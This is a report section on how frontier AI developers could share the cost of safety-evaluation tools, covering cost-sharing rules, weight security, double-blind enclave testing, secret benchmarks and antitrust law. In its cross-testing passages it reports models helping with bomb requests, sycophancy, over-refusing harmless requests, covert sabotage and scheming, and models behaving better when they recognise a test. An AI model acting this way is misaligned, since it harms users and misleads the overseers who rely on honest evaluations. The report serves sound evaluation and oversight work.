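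Real needs may not be nested, since one developer may want more biology tests and another more hacking tests. The developers can still split the cost of each component equally among those that use it, and this again gives the Shapley value, provided the cost of one component doesn't depend on the others.

### How American nuclear plants share a reserve

The American nuclear industry has used a similar rule for decades. Each plant owns its installed equipment and, since the 2011 Fukushima accident, has also kept portable pumps and generators on site for emergencies. Southern Company's *National SAFER Response Centers* describes more equipment, held in Memphis and Phoenix, that can reach any American plant within 24 hours. SAFER stands for Strategic Alliance for FLEX Emergency Response, and FLEX is the industry's plan for extreme natural disasters.

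SAFER grew out of Pooled Inventory Management, a pool of spare parts that started in 1980. According to Pooled Inventory Management (2023), 39 companies with 94 reactors share an inventory worth $247 million. When one plant's emergency diesel engine failed catastrophically, the plant had the pool's spare in service 15 days later and saved about $18 million.

The pool has 202 equipment committees, each for one item or type of item. Only plants that could use the equipment can join its committee, and the members share the costs of buying, storing and maintaining it equally. Setting up a committee typically costs $9,000 to $12,000, which the members also split. This is the component rule applied to equipment such as pumps and motors instead of sets of tests. The pool later allowed committees to use agreed percentages instead of equal shares.

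SAFER has a different rule for equipment that most plants want. It explained in 2014 that all reactor units share the cost of an item equally if at least 70% of them agree to buy it. Members of smaller committees pay for more specialised items, such as water-treatment equipment. In the developers' example, only A and B want agent environments. They are two of the three developers, or 67%, so only they would pay. If three out of four wanted them, the fourth would have to pay 0.5 for something it didn't use.

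That seems unfair to the fourth developer, but once support has passed 70%, a member can't reduce its bill by pretending not to need the item. The rule probably also works because the operators need off-site support to comply with an order from their regulator. A frontier developer that disliked its share could leave without breaking any such order.

The running costs of the nuclear industry's two response centres are modest. GlobeNewswire's *Nuclear Industry Opens Memphis Response Center to Enhance Plant Safety* (2014) reports that each centre cost $40 million to set up and about $4 million a year to run. Spread over the 100 reactors then operating, the running costs of both centres came to about $80,000 per reactor a year.

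Southern Nuclear, the company that manages the pool, says the nuclear industry chose the pool for SAFER partly because it already had contracts and accounts for sharing costs. AI developers might start by sharing the cost of something cheap, such as sandbox repairs, and later use the same contract for more expensive items.

Reactors are easy to count, but AI developers have no equivalent unit. A fee per model would charge the same for a small model as for a very large one.

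### When members misstate their needs

All these rules rely on information from the members. Under the Shapley value, A can reduce its share by claiming that it could maintain its own system for 5 instead of 6. Its bill falls by 0.33, and B and C each pay 0.17 more. The others would find the claim hard to disprove, because A has never run its system under those conditions.

The component rule offers fewer opportunities to lie, at least if the group can keep non-payers out. If B claims not to need agent environments, it saves 1 but loses access to them. But if the environments are open source, B can still use them and free ride. Under this rule, a member's share never rises when another joins. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) notes that rules with this property prevent members from gaining even by lying together.

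The disadvantage is that some worthwhile work doesn't get done. Suppose agent environments cost 2 and are worth 1.5 to A and 0.9 to B. B refuses to pay 1 for them, which leaves A with a bill of 2, so A refuses too. The work doesn't get done, even though it is worth 2.4 to the two developers together.

A bidding scheme could avoid this. In *Cost Allocation and Demand Revelation in Public Enterprises*, Young proposes that users bid for a service and an organiser serves the group whose total bids most exceed the cost of serving it. Young proves that there is always a set of bids that no user or group would want to change, and that with these bids the right users get the service. Here A could bid 1.2 and B 0.8. But any bid from A between 1.1 and 1.5 would also work if B paid the rest, so each developer would have a reason to hold out for a lower price.

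If the group can measure use, it can correct the bill afterwards. The Marine Spill Response Corporation (MSRC), an American non-profit that keeps equipment for cleaning up oil spills, does this for tankers. If a company lists 120 tankers in its response plan but only 12 visit the United States that year, all 120 are covered and the company pays for 12. It first pays an estimated amount, then receives a credit or a further invoice at the end of the year, according to MSRC. Developers could do the same with the number of models they test, although detailed records of use might reveal business secrets.

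MSRC's *Marine Preservation Association Membership* explains that companies pay these dues to a separate association, which provides all the funding for MSRC's response equipment and staff, so MSRC's income doesn't depend on the number of spills. This is a good argument against charging developers only by the test run, because a maintenance team also has to be ready in quiet months and its programmers need regular salaries.

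A group could also split part of the bill equally and the rest by use. In 2024, OSRL, an international oil-spill cooperative, charged shipping companies a base fee of $15,000 plus a fee per vessel. The fee per tanker fell from $1,400 in the smallest fleets to $1,100 in the largest, and a company's total fee stopped rising at 50 tankers. If A, B and C split 3 of their total bill of 8 equally and the other 5 by use, they would pay 3.5, 2.67 and 1.83, which is in the core. C would have a reason to leave only if they split more than half the bill equally.

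### Paying in staff or computing credits

Some developers may prefer to lend engineers or provide computing instead of paying cash. The group then has to decide what these contributions are worth. Suppose A pays 2 of its 4.25 in computing credits at list price. If A owns the computers and they would otherwise be idle, the credits cost it much less than 2. The maintenance team may not need the credits, because most of its budget, like that of Inspect Evals, would probably go on salaries.

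The nuclear pool has a similar problem when a plant wants to contribute a spare part it already owns. The pool buys the part, usually at fair market value, and the plant then pays its share of the committee's costs like any other member, according to Pooled Inventory Management. The developers' group could likewise bill A for the full 4.25 in cash and buy computing from A only if the team needed it, at no more than an outside supplier would charge.

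Engineers' time is harder to price because their skills differ, and an engineer on loan may prioritize the faults that affect their own employer. The group could pay the employer an agreed daily rate and let the maintenance team's manager assign the work.

### Joining late and leaving early

A developer that joins in the second year benefits from repairs that others have already paid for. *PIM 101*, a presentation by the managers of Pooled Inventory Management, shows how that pool deals with this. In its example, three members pay $10 each for a $30 pump. When a fourth joins, it pays $7.50, and the others each get $2.50 back. Under the "No Waiting In The Bushes" rule, the newcomer also has to wait before it can withdraw the pump. Otherwise a plant could save money by joining only after its own pump had failed.

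The pool doesn't reduce the price as equipment ages. That may be reasonable for a pump in storage, but it would overcharge late users of a test suite. If a fourth developer joined halfway through the 10.8-month life of the $6 million suite, it would pay $1.5 million under the pool's rule. Only half the suite's useful life would remain, so a fairer price would be a quarter of the remaining $3 million, or $0.75 million.

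With the lower price, a developer could wait to see whether the suite was good and let the others take the risk. A minimum membership period or a joining fee would discourage this. OSRL's *Membership calculator* lists a fee of £50,000 for international oil companies that join as full members and £7,500 for companies that want cover only for particular sites.

A newcomer may not benefit every existing member. Under the Shapley value, A and B would pay 4.5 and 2.5 without C. When C joins, A's share falls to 4.25 and B's stays at 2.5, so B has no financial reason to vote for C. In the nuclear pool, any participant can join any committee if it can use the equipment.

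A large member's departure can cost the others much more than a small member's. If C leaves, A and B together pay only 0.25 more, but if A leaves, the combined bill for B and C rises by 1.25, from 3.75 to 5. It would rise further if the group had already hired staff for three members.

A member leaving the nuclear pool must give a year's notice, after which it owes nothing more for storage. It gets its deposit back only if another plant withdraws the equipment, but it receives part of the proceeds if the pool sells it. The managers list the wait for repayment among the pool's drawbacks. Developers sharing only upkeep would have no deposit to recover, because the team would already have spent the money on repairs. They would also need a notice period much shorter than a year for a test suite like the one above.

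### When companies grow

A fixed formula can produce very different bills from one year to the next. Suppose C's revenue grows from 1 to 10 while A's and B's stay the same. C's share by revenue rises from 0.4 to 2.76. C paid too little before and would now pay more than it would on its own, although its test system hasn't changed.

A minimum and a maximum would prevent this. Each developer would pay at least the cost it adds to the group and at most what it would pay alone, with revenue determining its share only between those limits. With the original revenues, C would pay its minimum of 1, and of the remaining 7, A would pay 3.68 and B would pay 3.32. This division is in the core, although A and B would save nothing by keeping C. The group would have to re-estimate the limits whenever members' systems changed.

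Wide fee bands make bills steadier. OSRL's *Membership* divides full members into six bands according to their oil production plus half their refining capacity. A company that produces 800,000 barrels a day and can refine 400,000 counts as 1,000,000, which puts it in the second-highest band. It stays in that band as long as its total is between 950,000 and 1,075,000. A company's band also determines how many shares it holds in the cooperative, from 100 in the lowest band to 600 in the highest.

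For AI developers, the bands would have to be much wider, or a fast-growing company could pass through several in a year. The group may also need to change the formula, and members that benefit from the current one will resist. Alaska Clean Seas, an oil-spill cooperative on Alaska's North Slope, avoided part of this conflict when it created a separate class for companies that don't produce oil. Three such companies had already joined under the old rules, and they continued to pay the higher annual fee and kept their board seats, according to Nelson's *Clean Seas adds associate membership*.

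## Model weights and secret test material

Developers can't share every tool, even if they agree on how to split the cost. Some tests require a developer to give the tester access to its model weights, and others lose their value if the developer sees the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem.

### Why developers guard their weights

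A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone who has them can run the model. They are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send it in about four and a half hours. A thief gets the product of all the research, data and computing that went into training without paying for any of it.

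A developer can't undo the theft of its model weights. If somebody steals a key to a paid service, as happened to METR, the provider can cancel the key and stop the loss, but stolen weights keep working. The developer may not notice the theft, because the original file is still in place. The thief can make more copies and train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the classifiers that monitor the model on the developer's servers don't come with the file. Part of the damage may therefore fall on the public.

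The savings from shared upkeep are tiny compared with the potential loss from stolen weights. In the earlier example, each of three developers saved $0.6 million a year. If losing its weights would cost a developer $1 billion, an increase of just 0.06 percentage points in the yearly chance of theft would cancel that saving. Cheaper maintenance is therefore a poor reason for developers to accept an arrangement that exposes their weights.

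Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. People with that level of access tend to be the developer's employees or to have a similarly close relationship with it.

Most maintenance doesn't need a secret model, however, because a team can check its repairs on one that anyone can download. It could also use a model that several developers created together for safety evaluation, another form of cooperation that Felstead suggests.

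### What testers can find with each kind of access

Testers with ordinary access send text to a model and read its replies through an application programming interface (API), as customers' programs do. This is enough for question sets, tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and experts' attempts to get around safeguards. It is also enough for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

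The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* arranges such tests in tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Surprising results lead to one or two weeks of more manual work, and a large jump in ability can lead to several weeks of expert testing. All these methods measure what a model does, so they can miss an ability that the testers failed to draw out, and a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well.

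Developers can give testers somewhat more than ordinary access without revealing their weights. They can switch off filters, show the model's private reasoning, or provide a version trained not to refuse requests.

With internal access, a tester can also read or change a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Trask and colleagues list several uses. In probing, a tester looks for patterns of activations that accompany a particular behaviour, such as deception. In steering, the tester strengthens or weakens a pattern and observes the effect. If a model behaves worse after the tester suppresses the pattern for "this is a test", its earlier good behaviour was misleading. A tester can also check the probability the model assigned to each word of a benchmark question, which may reveal that it has memorised the question. None of this is conclusive, because a pattern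 that accompanied deception in the tester's examples may mean something else in new ones.

Some outside evaluators now get this kind of access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Apollo will assess whether the models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI is still training them, which an API for released models would not allow. Other developers will benefit only from what the evaluators publish or learn.

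### Three places to run a test

Developers could send their models to a common facility. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, started a similar programme in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, some participants submit models and others submit test data, which NIST keeps out of model training. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

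A common facility lets developers pool almost everything, including computers and staff. But if it holds the model weights of five frontier developers, one break-in could expose all five. Each developer would also keep its own copy, so the facility would add to the existing risk. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine outside scrutiny will need simpler bureaucratic procedures and technical infrastructure that can handle many more tests.

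Each developer could instead run the shared tool on its own premises. The weights stay where they are, and every developer can receive the same fixes. This works well for frameworks and sandboxes, which contain nothing secret. If the tool includes secret test questions, the developer's staff can probably read them.

The last option is to run the test on the model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. Neither side can see what the other has put in, and even the company that owns the computer can't read the contents.

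| | Common facility | Developer's premises | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the weights | The developer and perhaps the facility's staff | The developer | The developer |
| Who can read secret questions | Their owner and perhaps the facility's staff | Their owner and the developer | Their owner |
| Main costs | Large computers, guards and staff | Installing and supporting the tool at each company | Renting machines, reviewing code and negotiating each test |
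| What developers can pool | Nearly everything | Code, repairs and instructions | Enclave software, checks on that software, and secret tests |

For ordinary maintenance, the second arrangement is the obvious choice. Enclaves are worth the trouble when the questions are secret too.

### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own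 questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The enclave ran on Google's cloud, on a machine with one NVIDIA H100 processor. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, managed the exchange. Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
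2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. Each side compares it with the fingerprint it expects before sending anything. A change to the software would change the fingerprint.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads its questions and code. Either can hide parts of its code from the other, provided that an automatic check shows the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
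4. Both sides approve the code, and the enclave runs it.
5. The results go to whichever party or parties they agreed on beforehand.

In the pilot, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the model's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In the AILuminate test, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. The pilot is evidence that the method is feasible, but Trask and colleagues published no scores, so readers can't tell whether the model did worse on secret questions than on public ones.

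It was a clear advance on a 2024 trial that OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes. In that trial, the British institute and Anthropic used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of a secret one, and the test had five rows of public data.

The guarantees in the pilot were weaker than the procedure suggests. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't conspire against them. Here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and provided the services that signed and verified the fingerprint report, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design ideally requires. Gemini also needed some proprietary code that the team could neither open to inspection nor restrict to approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Developers who shared an enclave could reduce the extra trust required in the cloud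 company by hiring one that doesn't own any of the models.

Model size is another limitation. The H100 in the pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would need at least 25 H100s just to hold the weights. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of machines as the next milestone.

NVIDIA puts the extra computing for encryption at less than 5%, or at most $500 on a $10,000 test, though the pilot didn't measure it. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, and several developers could share much of this work. They could agree on one standard contract and pay one team to maintain the enclave software. They could also pay independent programmers to rebuild that software from its public source and publish the fingerprint. If it didn't match the enclave's, every member would know that something was wrong.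 This wasn't fully possible in the pilot, because outsiders can't exactly reproduce Google's operating system for enclaves.

NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. If developers adopted a common standard, they would share more of the enclave software they have to maintain.

Enclaves can also support internal access. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, worked with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on a design that lets an auditor record activations and steer a model inside the enclave. The design restricts what the auditor can take out, which is essential because activations can reveal weights. Many steps inside a model have the form

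y = Wx

where x is a list of numbers going in, y is the list coming out, and W is a table of weights. An auditor who exports enough pairs of x and y can calculate W. If x has 10,000 numbers, 10,000 sufficiently different pairs are enough in principle, and a model may produce that many while reading one long document. An auditor should therefore be able to take out a summary, such as how often a pattern appeared, but not the raw activations.

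### Tools that each developer has to refit

Some tools need adjusting to every model, even if all the developers trust one another. A classifier that reads text can check replies from any model. A probe reads activations, so it works only on the model for which somebody fitted it. A simple probe calculates

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at one point in the model, and w and b are numbers learned from examples. To fit the probe, an engineer runs examples of honest and deceptive answers through the model, records h each time, and finds the w and b that best separate the two groups. The engineer then checks the probe on new examples. Another company's model may have a list of a different length. Even if the length is the same, the 500th number in one model has no reason to mean the same as the 500th in another, because each model developed its own internal patterns during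 training.

The developers can share the method, the code and the examples, but each has to fit the probe itself. Suppose this common work costs M a year, fitting the tool to one model costs F, and each of N developers has m new models a year. A developer's yearly cost falls from

M + mF to M/N + mF

If M is $2 million, F is $0.5 million and five developers each have four new models a year, sharing cuts each developer's cost from $4 million to $2.4 million, a saving of 40%. If they each have twelve new models, it cuts the cost from $8 million to $6.4 million. The saving is still $1.6 million, but that is only 20% of the cost. The percentage saved falls as developers release models more often.

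A probe may also need refitting after further training of the same model. The developer must at least check that the probe still works, which requires internal access, and would probably use its own staff for this.

### Why test owners hide their questions

Test owners, by contrast, worry about exposing their questions. If they send them through an ordinary API, the model's developer can read them and may later train on them, which would contaminate the test. Even if the developer promises not to keep the questions, they could still get into the training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test data.

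Keeping test questions secret doesn't prevent every kind of cheating, because a developer can still use the scores to choose which result to publish. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier lab that tried 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking and published the best one's result. Suppose 27 equally good versions each have an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 322-question test. The best version will score about 55.6% on average, purely by luck. A group that shares a secret test should therefore limit how often each member can run it, or require members to report every score.

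Biological and cyber tests can also be dangerous themselves. To test whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, specialists have to work out how that person would do it, and the best questions concern the steps where beginners fail. The answers and grading criteria are probably more dangerous than the questions, since they show how to get past those steps. A test's owner can reduce this danger by sending a developer only the questions and grading the model's answers itself. This costs more because the owner has to grade every run.

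FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI recently worked with CAISSI, the American government's AI testing centre (formerly CAISI), on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have both good and bad uses. Scale withholds the questions so that models can't learn them, but it has already used them to test about 30 frontier models. It presumably reached many of these through their developers' APIs, in which case the questions stay secret only if the developers keep no copies or never train on them.

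### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is an example of controlled sharing. Its 322 questions concern practical problems in virus laboratories, such as why an experiment has failed. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund helped pay for the test. The owners don't publish the full set of questions, but they let selected developers and evaluators use it. Several companies can therefore test their models on the same questions without each having to hire virologists to write its own or hand over its weights.

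Controlled access keeps test questions from the public more reliably than from developers. Once a company has the questions, only its promises and internal rules prevent it from training on them.

An owner could check whether a model had been trained on a test like this by holding some questions back. Suppose it gave developers 242 of the 322 questions and kept 80. If a model did much better on the 242 than on the 80, it had probably been trained on the 242. With scores around 50%, however, a gap of up to about 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The check would catch a model that had memorised the test but could miss one that had learned only a few answers. Holding back more questions would make the check more sensitive but leave developers fewer to use.

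The owner could also put a few unique decoy questions in each company's copy, so that if the test leaked, the owner could tell whose copy it was. An enclave would be safer still, because the developers would never see the questions. The Gemini pilot is encouraging because its AILuminate questions included biological and chemical hazards.

Developers that share the cost of a secret test would be funding questions they aren't allowed to read. A developer that suspected a question was faulty couldn't check for itself, so the group would need a reviewer whom both the developers and the test's owner trusted.

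### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI have already tested each other's models without exchanging weights. In June and early July 2025, each ran some of its internal safety tests on the other's public models through ordinary API access. Each also relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the tests could run. They published the results on 27 August.

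*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and compared them with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude simulated users and situations in thousands of conversations. Another copy of Claude scored the results, usually without being told which model it was scoring.

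Bowman and colleagues found worrying behaviour in every model but considered none of them severely misaligned. In these simulated settings, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, including requests for advice on bombs and terrorist attacks. The reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's models on most tests, though it refused harmless requests more often. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. In some conversations, models came to encourage what appeared to be a user's delusions.

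OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more things up. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best on tests for scheming.

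These results don't reliably rank the two companies' models. Anthropic designed its conversation software for Claude, and the software made models request tools in plain text instead of through OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations. Claude did better at sabotaging tasks without being noticed, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to this kind of mismatch between model and software. They also had to leave out o3-pro, which didn't work with their software, and any test that required a model's private reasoning.

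OpenAI's tests had a similar bias. People had found some of the attack prompts by experimenting on particular models, and OpenAI reused them on Claude. Claude may have had other weaknesses that those prompts didn't expose. Even tests that need only ordinary access therefore take work to refit to another model, though adapting software to another company's API is much easier than refitting a probe.

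The companies also tested only released models, so customers would already have had access to any dangerous ability. The exercise was therefore no substitute for testing before release. It was valuable mainly for finding blind spots. For example, OpenAI found some unusual scenarios that Anthropic tried useful because it doesn't prioritize them in its own testing.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how easy it would be to repeat the exercise. OpenAI describes the tests as straightforward to run, but says better shared software and more standardisation would make future exercises easier. Developers could pay for that software jointly. Bowman and colleagues stress how much organisation such exercises take and expect them to be a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They think publishing test materials can reach more developers, and Anthropic has released several of its own. Publishing is simpler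 than sharing secret tests, but models may then be trained on the published material.

### Plans for mutual testing in 2026

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Later reports about a new agreement on mutual testing contradict each other.

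The Information first reported the negotiations in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Drawing on that report, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a legally binding agreement that the companies were still negotiating. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep data from the tests. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had dropped the deal after reaching the contract stage. None of these reports describes a signed agreement, so the 2025 exercise remains the only confirmed case of the two companies testing each other's models.

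The reported terms would not have required either company to share weights. Like the 2025 exercise, they would have covered only models already on sale and relied on promises of secrecy rather than the technical protection of an enclave. The companies would still have needed lawyers to settle what each could keep and, because they are competitors, what information they could exchange.

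## Competition law and the exclusion of rivals

Frontier developers compete for the same customers, so competition law applies to any contract between them, including one to repair test software together. The main American provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements outright (*per se*), such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, because they are so often harmful that a judge need not examine the effects of each one. Good intentions are no defence for these agreements. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, examining an agreement's purpose and effects and weighing its benefits to competition against the harm.

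### Where shared upkeep falls

In the November 2025 paper, Felstead applies these standards to cooperation on AI safety. The last row of this table extends that analysis to shared upkeep.

| What developers agree to do | Standard a court would probably apply |
|---|---|
| Charge a minimum price for their safest models | Outright condemnation |
| Leave businesses to one developer and consumers to another | Outright condemnation |
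| Pause development when any member's model fails a danger test | Outright condemnation, though developers could contest this |
| Test each other's models or report safety incidents to each other | Rule of reason |
| Pay one team to repair software they all use | Rule of reason |

Pauses are the hardest case. A developer that pauses on its own doesn't break Section 1, because it has made no agreement, and neither do developers that pause because a law requires it. A contract to pause together is risky because it restricts output. Felstead also considers a scheme in which each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed. One company's failure would still stop another's work, so a court might treat the scheme as a joint limit on output. Objective tests and an independent auditor would help the developers argue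 that the court should apply the rule of reason.

A contract that only pays for repairs doesn't limit what anyone can sell. But if the members add a clause barring the release of any model that fails the shared test, they have made something close to a pausing agreement. The contract should therefore leave each member free to release its models regardless of their scores.

Developers would probably do better to defend shared upkeep as a way to get the same software for less money than as protection against a catastrophe. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one expert objects to weighing safety against harm to competition and thinks the Supreme Court may already have ruled it out. The expert cites a 1978 case in which a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that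 cheap engineering endangered the public. The court rejected this argument.

### Bills that reveal a release

Companies that know each other's plans can compete less hard without ever agreeing to. For this reason, Felstead counts projected release dates among the information that developers should be wary of exchanging. A bill based on use can give them away. A member that knows its own use, u, and its share of the bill, s, can calculate what everybody else used:

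others' use = u/s − u

Suppose developers A, B and C normally run 100 tests a month each. In June A runs its usual 100 tests, but its share of the bill falls from a third to 10%. B and C must have run 900 tests between them, so A can guess that one of them is about to release a model. If the group had only two members, A would know which developer it was.

An independent administrator could collect the usage records and keep them from the members, but members could still work out the total from their bills. They could instead pay fixed instalments, corrected once a year for actual usage. Each member would learn how much the others had tested during the year, but not when. Fault reports need similar protection, because a developer may have to describe an unreleased model to explain what went wrong. Engineers on loan from one member shouldn't read another's reports.

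Hiring an administrator doesn't remove the legal risk. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two American appeals court decisions on software that recommends prices. Both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public data. In February 2026 the British competition authority began investigating whether hotel chains had shared information through a common data provider. These cases concern pricing tools and hotels, but an administrator with five developers' test records would also hold sensitive data from rivals. The administrator should give members only their own bills and the repaired software.

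### Buying together

Developers that buy test questions or experts' time together may become powerful enough to push prices down. Suppose three developers each planned to buy 100 similar test tasks at $50,000 each, for a total of $15 million. If they buy one set of 100 and share it, they save $10 million. If they also use their position as the main buyer to cut the price to $40,000 per task, they save another $1 million at the suppliers' expense. The $10 million saving would help them in court because it comes from avoiding duplication, but the additional $1 million could count against them.

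The danger depends on how many other customers the suppliers have. A few developers can hardly affect the pay of ordinary programmers, but they may be the main customers of virologists who write questions about dangerous experiments. If they agreed on a maximum fee for these experts, they would be fixing a price, even though they are the buyers. The administrator should therefore buy only what the shared tools need and invite competing offers. Each member should stay free to hire the same people separately, at whatever rate it likes.

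### Fees and small developers

A fee that is trivial for large developers can exclude a small one. If five companies split a $10 million bill equally, each pays $2 million. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $20 million. An extra user of shared software adds little to the cost of maintaining it, so the group could charge the small company $100,000 and still be better off than if it excluded the company, provided that serving it costs less than that. Membership should be open to any developer that meets published conditions, with lower fees for smaller companies.

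Secret tests make open membership harder. In the earlier example of a club whose members might leak the questions, the best size was five. Preventing leaks is a legitimate reason to refuse a sixth member, but it is also a convenient excuse for excluding a rival. The group could avoid this problem by testing outsiders' models without giving their developers the questions. This is especially easy with open-weight models, which the group can download and test on its own computers.

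Open-weight developers could still be at a disadvantage if the test scores a whole service, including the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the classifiers out. The group could report separate scores for the model and the service, and give open-weight developers a vote on the test's design. Separate scores would show whether an open-weight model had failed because of its own behaviour or because of how its developer distributes it, though neither measure would make the model safer.

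A maintenance group would face a more serious objection if it gave members access to something better than repairs. AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* describes Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses an Anthropic model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members get exclusive access to a model that Anthropic describes as far more capable than any publicly available one. An April 2026 analysis in ProMarket argued that this arrangement could violate Section 1. A maintenance group can avoid the same complaint by offering members only products that their rivals can also buy.

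### When everyone needs the test

A voluntary test can become a condition of entering the market if customers start asking for a score or insurers require one. California already requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and a shared test could well come to count as one, which would add to the pressure. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences whether and when a competitor's model passes it.

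Another expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards and justifying them as safety measures. The best protection is to limit the maintenance team to repairing the software and correcting faulty questions, and to let governments, customers or independent evaluators decide what score is good enough. The group should also publish the scoring rules, have an outsider hear appeals and let any developer take the test at cost.

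This separation would be harder for a body whose purpose is to set standards. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026), three leading developers are planning one. Companies that signed the White House accord have also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Gan notes may raise antitrust concerns.

### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

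An existing American law already offers joint projects some protection. Congress passed it in 1984 for joint research and later extended it to production and to organisations that develop standards. The act exempts nobody from competition law, but Felstead describes three advantages for a joint venture:

1. Courts must apply the rule of reason to the contract, even under similar state laws.
2. A venture that notifies the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can limit any damages to the actual harm. Courts otherwise award three times that amount, so a venture that had caused $10 million of harm would pay $10 million instead of $30 million.
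3. If somebody sues the venture and loses, the venture may be able to recover its legal fees.

The act covers testing, the exchange of research information, the provision of services and the running of shared facilities. Felstead thinks it would probably cover developers that design attack tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. A jointly funded repair team seems to fit equally well. The rule-of-reason protection applies only to people making or carrying out a contract. That would be a problem for informal cooperation but not for shared upkeep, since the parties have to agree in advance how to divide the cost.

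The act doesn't protect exchanges of information about costs, prices or sales among members unless the venture reasonably requires them. This is another reason to divide the bill by component, since members then don't have to reveal what each would spend alone. If the group did need private cost estimates, the administrator could collect them in confidence. The act also excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, so it wouldn't protect a promise to withhold models that fail the shared test.

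### After the guidelines

In 2000 the Department of Justice and the FTC published guidelines on how they would judge collaborations between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones", within which the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful. One covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, and another covered joint research when at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it.

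The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 as outdated. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented. Ferguson later became chairman and described the withdrawal as "made entirely out of spite and resentment", AI Central reports. In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. The comment period closed in May, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still working on the new guidelines.

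The withdrawal probably hurt frontier developers less than it might seem. Felstead acknowledges that the safety zones would not have helped them much, because a few companies dominate the field. The developers did lose the agencies' official explanation of how they would analyse a more concentrated group.

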